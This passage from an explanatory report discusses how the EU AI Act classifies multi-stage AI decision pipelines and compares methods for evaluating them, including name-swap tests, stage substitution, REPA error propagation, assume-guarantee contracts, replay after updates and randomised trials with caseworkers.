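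The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that help officials decide on public benefits, credit or asylum. Article 6(3) exempts some of these systems if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence decisions, and also meet one of four conditions. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) quotes the conditions, which include performing a "narrow procedural task" or a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their reliability or behaviour.

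Many upstream models, viewed on their own, seem only to prepare material for a later step. The law firm Freshfields cites turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and a language model does this when it labels a letter. BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?* lists summarising documents as a function that may be exempt. Providers assess their own systems, so a provider could reasonably conclude that its summariser only prepares a file for an official.

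The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close much of this gap. If several AI systems jointly influence an individual decision, the draft treats them as one system. A module can't keep its exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision. A preparatory function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to avoid the high-risk category.

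If the grant office were an EU public body deciding on essential benefits, its misstatement flag would probably not qualify. The flag influences who faces a review, and it arguably profiles applicants by judging their reliability. The status of the five-line summary is less clear because it depends on how much the summary influences caseworkers. That influence is hard to establish, and the British asylum pilot was too small to do so. The AI Act requires a provider to classify its system before selling it or putting it into service, when there may be no evidence about how officials will use it.

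Classification also depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions and marketing. A company might sell a sentiment labeller for sorting customer complaints, a use that is not on the high-risk list. If a benefits office then used the labels to assess claimants, the office could take on a provider's legal duties, according to the European Commission. It might then be responsible for a model it can't inspect. Under the draft, if a supplier markets a general-purpose system for almost any use, excluding high-risk uses in the small print may not count.

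The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through a package that includes an amending regulation, published on 24 July 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For stand-alone systems, such as those used in welfare and credit, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it moved to 2 August 2028.

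The quoted conditions and the draft guidelines date from May, before the amendment. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### What a better component test would have caught

Component tests have advantages. If a developer is considering three models for each stage of a five-stage pipeline, testing every model once takes 15 tests, whereas testing every possible pipeline takes 3⁵ = 243. Component tests are also easy to repeat after an update, and they can locate a fault when an end-to-end evaluation shows only that one exists. Raman and colleagues add that the provider of a general-purpose model can't know all its future uses. They propose that providers disclose who receives their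 models and that the organisations deploying them test for fairness in context.

Many harms also come from faulty components. The most common mechanism in Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents was an AI failure, meaning an error, a malfunction or bias, which was involved in 89 of them. But the sample comes from a database that relies on news reports, so less dramatic integration harms are probably under-reported.

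In one of Hoffmann's cases, an Arkansas algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. It gave wrong results for more than 19% of recipients, and the errors were discovered only in a court case. Ordinary testing on a few people with those conditions could have exposed the errors and might have prevented the harm.

In the other case, which was a pipeline, the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English tests on behalf of visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled visas based on the results. Hoffmann classifies this as a failure of human oversight, but a trial with recordings of people known to have taken their own tests would probably have shown that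 the software flagged almost everyone.

The same question can be asked of other failures described so far. The answers are judgements in hindsight.

| Failure | Would a better component test have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin's extra false alarms for Black and Hispanic pupils | Yes, by comparing error rates between groups |
| Gemma's less direct wording about women's health | Yes, by swapping the gender in each record |
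| A list of quantities that omits how they are related | Only if the tester knew what the next stage needed |
| A new model that pushes more letters over an old threshold | Only if the tester compared the two models' scores at that threshold |
| The false gun alert in Baltimore County | In part, because a better detector might have recognised the bag of crisps |
| A Dutch tick for possible fraud that another department read as proof | No |
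| Slower responses to 911 calls in Chicago | No |

In Baltimore County, better image recognition would make such alerts rarer without ensuring that the next cancellation reached the principal.

To catch the omitted relationships and the old threshold, the tester needs information about the next stage. A supplier with hundreds of customers can't collect that from each one, but a customer can supply its own threshold or a sample of what its next stage needs. The more of this information a component test includes, the closer it comes to testing the pipeline, and the less its result applies to other customers.

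## Methods for testing the whole pipeline

An organisation that runs a pipeline has real cases, its own decision rule and the staff who use the output, all of which its suppliers lack. It can therefore run an end-to-end evaluation, which feeds cases in at the start and measures the final decision. These evaluations range from rerunning a few hundred altered letters to running trials that last for months.

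### Changing one detail in the source

One of the simplest tests compares letters that are identical except for a personal detail, such as the applicant's name:

1. Copy a sample of real letters and change only that detail in the copies.
2. Run both versions through every stage up to the decision.
3. Run some unchanged letters twice to see how often the decision changes anyway.
4. Count the pairs in which only one version leads to a review, separately for each direction.

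Suppose the grant office does this with 2,000 letters, using a name common in group A in one version of each letter and a name common in group B in the other. The table compares the office where a flag adds 15 points with the one where a flag alone triggers a review.

| Outcome for only one version | Flag | Review, flag adds 15 points | Review, flag triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B name | 80 | 12 | 64 |
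| Group A name | 20 | 3 | 16 |
| Net difference | 60 (3%) | 9 (0.45%) | 48 (2.4%) |

Testing the flag alone would give 3% in both offices, although the name causes about five times as many extra reviews in the second. If the differences were random, they would go in both directions about equally often, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the first office should test more letters. Neither office needs to know the right decision to run this test, because the facts in both versions are the same.

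Rickman tested a single stage this way, using gender-swapped care records. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested several stages together. It describes a prototype that helps court staff in Los Angeles check debt claims that the defendant hasn't answered. The prototype turns scanned filings into text, finds relevant pages, extracts quotations and recommends whether a claim meets each of seven legal requirements. The researchers ran each of 155 cases eight times, with defendants' names typical of men and women from four ethnic groups. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.76 percentage points between groups. A statistical test also ruled out gaps of two points or more, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

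The test measured accuracy, so it could have missed the effect of a name that made the tool too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. It also stopped at the recommendation, before a person acted on it. The researchers suggest that factual requirements leave less room for bias than open-ended judgements do, and that addresses and spending patterns still need testing.

A name swap would also miss the original problem at the grant office, where the people in group B write in a second language, because that difference affects the whole letter. An editor could rewrite the letters, but someone would have to check that the facts had stayed the same. If the office reviews only the 1,000 highest scores, it should change one letter at a time and leave the rest of the batch unchanged, because each applicant's result depends on the others.

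The result applies only to the pipeline as tested, so employers would have to test again each time they changed their pay policies. Dwork and colleagues point out that this is impractical because employers change those policies often.

### Replacing one stage's output with the correct one

To find out which stage causes wrong decisions, a tester can correct one stage's output by hand, rerun the later stages and count how many decisions change. The earlier comparison of the two grant offices did this for the flag.

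Nushi, Kamar and colleagues developed the method in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), using a system that captions pictures. A detector lists the objects and activities in a picture, a language model writes possible captions from the list, and a ranker chooses one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output, for example by removing objects that weren't in the picture. They then put the corrections back into the system, and workers rated the captions from before and after the corrections.

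| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to matter most. Even a perfect ranker could not give every picture a good caption, because for 19.2% of pictures most workers found no good caption among the ten best candidates.

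Some repairs made the result worse. For one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the language model wrote a caption about a person instead, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, because the language model often couldn't turn the corrected list into a sensible sentence. The correction cascades described earlier can also cause a repair to make the result worse.

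This makes it hard to tell how much each stage contributes to the errors. Suppose the grant office's reviewers see both the flag and the summary, and staff prepare correct versions of each for 1,000 letters. The table shows hypothetical numbers of wrong decisions.

| | Model's summary | Correct summary |
|---|---|---|
| Model's flag | 60 | 65 |
| Correct flag | 40 | 15 |

Correcting only the summary adds five wrong decisions, perhaps because a fuller summary mentions small inconsistencies that look suspicious alongside a false flag. If the flag is corrected first, correcting the summary removes 25 wrong decisions. An office that tested one repair at a time would conclude that the summary wasn't worth fixing. Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations of repairs. If the office needs a single figure for each stage, it can average the effect of each repair over the two possible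 orders. The flag then accounts for 35 of the 45 avoidable errors and the summary for 10.

The "decomposition tax" measures one interface using a related substitution, and repairs could make results worse there too. On one of the two maths tests that Bu and colleagues used, restoring the original problem just before the interface that lost information gave worse results than no repair for all seven models.

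Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 on the full set of corrections for 1,000 pictures, including the ratings. Legal or welfare cases would cost more. In the Los Angeles study, law students took an average of 14 minutes to apply the legal checklist to a case, and each case needed three students because they sometimes disagreed. The method also works only if people can read what one model passes to the next, so they couldn't correct the long row of numbers that some credit models take from a text. At the grant office, each version of a case would need reviewers who hadn't already seen that letter.

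### Planting errors and predicting their effects

A tester can also plant a known error and follow it through the pipeline, as in the earlier experiment with wrong figures in financial reports. Repeating this for every possible error and arrangement of models would take many runs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method that measures how each stage responds to errors and uses those measurements to predict how an error will affect the final output.

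The researchers run the same question with and without a planted error. At each stage, another language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores how much the input and output have changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for four kinds of problem: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. REPA then estimates two sets of weights for each stage:

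- The input map *A* predicts how changes in the source and in earlier stages' outputs alter what this stage receives.
- The response map *M* predicts how a change in what the stage receives alters what it produces.

With four kinds of problem, each map is a table of weights, so a factual error in the input can also predict irrelevance in the output. With only one kind, each weight is a single number. Suppose a planted error changes a letter by 0.5. The summariser receives the whole letter, and its response weight is 0.6, so its summary changes by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The next model receives the summary with a weight of 0.8 and part of the letter with a weight of 0.2:

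input change = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34.

If the response weight is 0.5, REPA predicts a change of 0.17 in the final output. For a longer pipeline, it repeats this at each stage, using each predicted output as part of the next input. Once it has the weights, it needs only the size of the original change and the order of the stages.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of models, including chains, debates and votes, using three models from the Qwen family. REPA predicted how strongly the final output would respond to an error in each test condition, and they compared the predicted ranking of the conditions with the actual one. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A direct regression, which predicts the change in the final output from the planted change without modelling the stages between, averaged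 0.47.

REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten subject areas, its rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and its average error from 0.02 to 0.49. It is therefore better suited to choosing which arrangement to investigate than to estimating how many people an error will harm.

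The method can also help locate a faulty stage. When the researchers disabled one agent (a model with its own role), REPA correctly identified that agent 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose output had changed most worked only 43% of the time, because this approach can mistake a fault's later effects for its source.

All the tests used question answering, and the final measure was a change in text rather than a decision about a person. A yes-or-no rule would be harder to model with fixed weights, because a small change in a score can either have no effect or reverse the decision. The observer can also make mistakes. In a separate check, its scores agreed well with those of two stronger models for factual errors (0.87 out of 1) but less well for invented content (0.60). That check used a different scoring procedure from the main predictions, so it doesn't confirm that the predictions are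 accurate.

### Agreed guarantees between stages

If no single party can test the whole pipeline, each party can make a promise about its own stage. In an assume-guarantee contract, a supplier might promise that its flag is wrong on at most 6% of letters, as long as the letters are legible and in English. Engineers have long used such contracts to check large systems in parts. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed using them for systems that contain neural networks. One proof would show that a component behaves safely if an assumption holds, and a second would show that the rest of the system meets that assumption. The main difficulty is finding suitable assumptions.

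A contract for a language model usually has to be a statement about probabilities. Suppose the grant office can measure two error rates:

- *u* is the share of cases in which the upstream output is wrong.
- *d* is the share of cases in which the downstream system would decide wrongly even with a correct upstream output.

If a final decision is wrong, at least one of these must have happened. If the upstream output was right and the downstream system decides correctly on right outputs, the decision would have been right. The share of wrong decisions can't exceed the sum of the two shares, because adding them counts every such case at least once:

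final error ≤ *u* + *d*.

This holds even if the two kinds of error tend to affect the same people. For the grant office, the flag's error rates come from the earlier example, and the second row is hypothetical.

| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag is wrong | 5.25% | 10% | 6.2% |
| Decision would be wrong with a correct flag | 2% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Most decisions that can be wrong | 7.25% | 13% | 8.4% |

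An office that promised an overall error rate below 10% could keep its promise while getting up to 13% of decisions about group B wrong. The contract should therefore set an error limit for each group.

A change in who applies can make the overall limit invalid. If the two groups become equal in size, the overall limit rises from 8.4% to 10.1%, even though neither stage has changed. The limit for each group still holds if the error rates within that group stay the same. But if group B starts sending more handwritten letters and the flag's error rate for that group rises to 16%, the group's limit rises to 19%. The office therefore has to monitor the letters it receives as well as the model.

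The bound may also be far above the real error rate. When a flag adds only 15 points, a wrong flag changes the decision in 15% of cases. The office can use that figure to tighten the bound for group A to 0.15 × 5.25% + 2% = 2.8%, and for group B to 4.5%. It would lose this tighter guarantee if it changed the scoring rule.

The wording of a contract can hide poor coverage. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, a run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does, so a run in which the assumption fails counts as a success. If only 60% of letters are legible and the flag is right on 95% of those, the supplier can report that 97% of cases satisfy the contract, because the illegible 40% all count as successes. A buyer should also ask how many cases meet the assumption.

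*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts for language-model agents, such as a care robot that checks on residents. One layer would check the robot's plan against instructions and policy, a second would check whether conditions permit the plan, and a third would check the robot's movements. The structure could stay the same after a model update, but someone would have to measure the error rates again. Uncertainty in those measurements also adds up with each added stage. The paper gives an illustrative calculation but does not test the contracts on a working system.

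The team-selection methods of Dwork and colleagues apply a similar idea to fairness. The designers need to know only which scoring rules are permitted, and the employer can later change its rule to another permitted one.

Even a precise numerical guarantee fails if the producer and user of an output interpret it differently. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that an error can fit an interface's format and still invalidate later reasoning. The Dutch tick for possible fraud was in a valid format, but debt collectors read it as proof of fraud.

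### Checking the evidence at an interface

A check at an interface tests whether the next stage has received all the evidence it needs and whether any of that evidence conflicts. To evaluate the check, a tester can deliberately damage some cases, then count how many problems the check detects and how many cases the pipeline then handles properly.

In August 2026, Rahman tested a three-stage pipeline on 60 cases drawn from complaints to a US financial regulator (*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*). Each case had four versions: a clean one, one that lost detail through compression, one with missing evidence and one with conflicting evidence. For each version, the model GLM-5.2 made a decision, audited it for evidence problems, and then tried to recover from them in an escalation stage.

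| Evidence | Decisions in a valid format | Successful decisions | Audits that detected a problem | Escalations that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 51% | n/a | n/a |
| Compressed | 85% | 0% | 48 of 48 | 0 of 43 |
| Partly missing | 58% | 0% | 41 of 41 | 0 of 32 |
| Conflicting | 79% | 0% | 52 of 52 | 0 of 37 |

The last two columns cover only outputs in a valid format. An office that monitored only format would have concluded that damaged evidence improved the pipeline.

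The study counted a decision as successful only if it had a valid format and the model itself judged it valid. A model that sensibly reported inadequate evidence could therefore count as a failure, so the 0% success rate doesn't mean that every decision was wrong. No independent person checked the outcomes, and the study used one model in a single run. It supports keeping separate records of format, evidence and recovery, but provides little evidence about how often real pipelines fail.

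Detecting an omission helps an applicant only if staff act on it. Suppose the grant office removes a decisive debt from 100 summaries, the check detects 90 of the omissions, and caseworkers reopen 60 of those letters. Together they have protected 60 people. The office also needs to measure the false-alarm rate, because a check that wrongly questions 5% of good summaries would send staff back to about 500 of the office's 10,000 letters. To detect omissions, the check needs access to the letter or a list of required facts.

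### Replaying past cases after an update

When a supplier changes a model, an office can run stored cases through the old and new versions and compare the decisions. It should keep everything else fixed, including the threshold, and then repeat the test with any new threshold it plans to use. If it has stored each stage's output, it can also see at which stage a difference began.

Staff need to establish the right answer only where the two versions' decisions differ. Suppose 40 of 1,000 decisions change, so staff read 40 letters instead of 1,000. They find that the new version is right in 28 cases and wrong in 12, which means the update reduces the number of wrong decisions by 16. But if 9 of the 12 new errors affect group B, which sends a fifth of the letters, the office has a reason to delay the update. This method won't reveal cases that both versions get wrong.

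Treating past decisions as correct would make the test unreliable. Worledge and colleagues re-examined 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled for the company claiming the money. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller sum, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, though six had serious defects. A new model that caught all six would score worse on agreement with the court than one that missed them.

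The sample should include cases that the old model didn't flag, or the office will learn little about the people that model missed. A small sample can also miss rare changes. If no decision changes in 300 randomly chosen cases, the true rate of change could still be about 1%. A replay can't show how the pipeline will handle new kinds of letters or how caseworkers will react to different summaries. To test new letters, the office can run the updated model alongside the old one for a while without showing staff the updated model's output.

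### Randomised trials with caseworkers

A pipeline that ends with a person needs a test that includes people. An office can randomly assign caseworkers to see only the summary, only the full file, or both, and compare how often they reach the right decision and how long they take.

Suppose caseworkers are right in 84% of cases with only the summary, 90% with only the file and 88% with both. Replacing the file with the summary lowers accuracy by six percentage points. Adding the summary to the file lowers it by two, perhaps because caseworkers then read the file less carefully. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 700 decisions in each group, and detecting a fall to 88% would take about 3,800. More would be needed if each caseworker made many of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. The asylum pilot was far smaller. For a group that sees only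 summaries, the office should use closed cases, so that no applicant's outcome depends on a summary alone.

Two trials compared law students who had only the documents with law students who also had AI help. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 students legal complaints with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% without reducing the measured quality of the work. The summary alone made no difference, and students were slower with both than with highlighting alone.

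Worledge and colleagues had 66 students review court cases with or without their tool's recommendations. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students working without it had avoided. Part of the gain may come from the trial's time limit. After ten minutes, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which could penalise slower reviewers. Court staff have about four minutes per case, so the benefit in a real court could be larger or smaller.

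Neither trial had a group that saw only the AI's output. They therefore can't show what happens when a summary replaces the file.

Asking people whether a summary influenced them is a poor substitute for a trial. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they preferred the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants said they were. This makes it harder to rely on asylum caseworkers' reports in interviews that summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, although choosing products or services is very different from deciding an asylum claim.

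### When caseworkers get used to the tool

A short trial can give the wrong answer because people change how they work. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. Suppose that, after six months, caseworkers would have these accuracy rates:

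| Experience with the tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 88% |
| Used it throughout | 82% |
| Used it until now, then lost it | 74% |

The tool produces an immediate gain of eight points, but this falls to a lasting gain of two as caseworkers get used to it, perhaps because they stop checking its output. Caseworkers who lose the tool do six points worse than those who never had it, which matters if the supplier's service fails.

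Many trials randomise individual cases, so each caseworker has the tool for some cases and not for others. If caseworkers in such a trial adapted to the tool as fully as those who always have it, they would be right in 82% of cases with the tool and 74% without. The trial would show a gain of eight percentage points, four times the true lasting benefit, because working with the tool had also worsened the caseworkers' decisions without it.

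Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising caseworkers instead. Some always have the tool, some never do, some start at different times and others stop at different times. This design separates the four situations in the table but needs more people for the same precision. The mathematics covers tools that recommend one decision and don't change during the trial. It doesn't cover summaries, though people can become used to them in the same way.

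A Los Angeles project tested a chatbot that explains benefit rules to caseworkers, both in a randomised trial and in ordinary use during a 14-week pilot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40% in the trial, but that use tended to decline during the pilot. Nava, which developed the chatbot, reports that the trial showed 125 caseworkers AI answers to hypothetical client questions. The trial therefore measured the effect of seeing an answer, and only the pilot tested whether busy caseworkers would ask for one.

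### Choosing a method

| Method | Correct answers needed | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one detail | None | The whole pipeline | Running each case at least twice |
| Substitution | For the replaced stage | The interfaces | Expert corrections |
| REPA | None, but a reliable observer | Every message between stages | About 100 measurements per agent |
| Contracts | For each stage and group | Error rates from every party | Labelled samples and monitoring |
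| Interface checks | Only for damaged test cases | Source and output | Following up alerts |
| Replay | Only where decisions differ | Both versions and stored cases | Storage and checking changes |
| Randomised trial | For a measure of accuracy | Caseworkers and files | Many hours of staff time |

An office with little money could start by changing one detail and replaying past cases, because both methods need few known correct answers. If it finds a problem, substitution can help locate the cause. A supplier that can't see its customers' decisions can still offer a contract and check its own interface. When officials make the final decision, a cheaper method that leaves them out can't replace a trial.

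Few of these methods have been used on public systems in operation. Interface checks have, since DBS runs them on its safeguarding summaries. DBS also tested the summary tool on real cases, in a test that resembled a replay but did not compare two versions. The Los Angeles court tool was a prototype tested on real files, the captioning system was commercial, and the work on REPA and on contracts for language-model agents is still research.

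Randomised trials have the strongest record. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested generative AI for deciding benefit claims and concluded that such tools need rigorous evaluation where officials use them. It also found that AI might reduce differences between officials.

Older trials tested a risk score that helps US judges decide whom to release before trial. Nielsen and colleagues report that in Dane County, Wisconsin, preliminary results showed little effect on judges' decisions overall, but the score tended to widen existing differences between male and female defendants. In Polk County, Iowa, judges made more lenient decisions in some cases and harsher ones in others, with no matching change in reoffending. The score is not a language model, but both trials measured what judges did with it, which a test of its accuracy could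 not.
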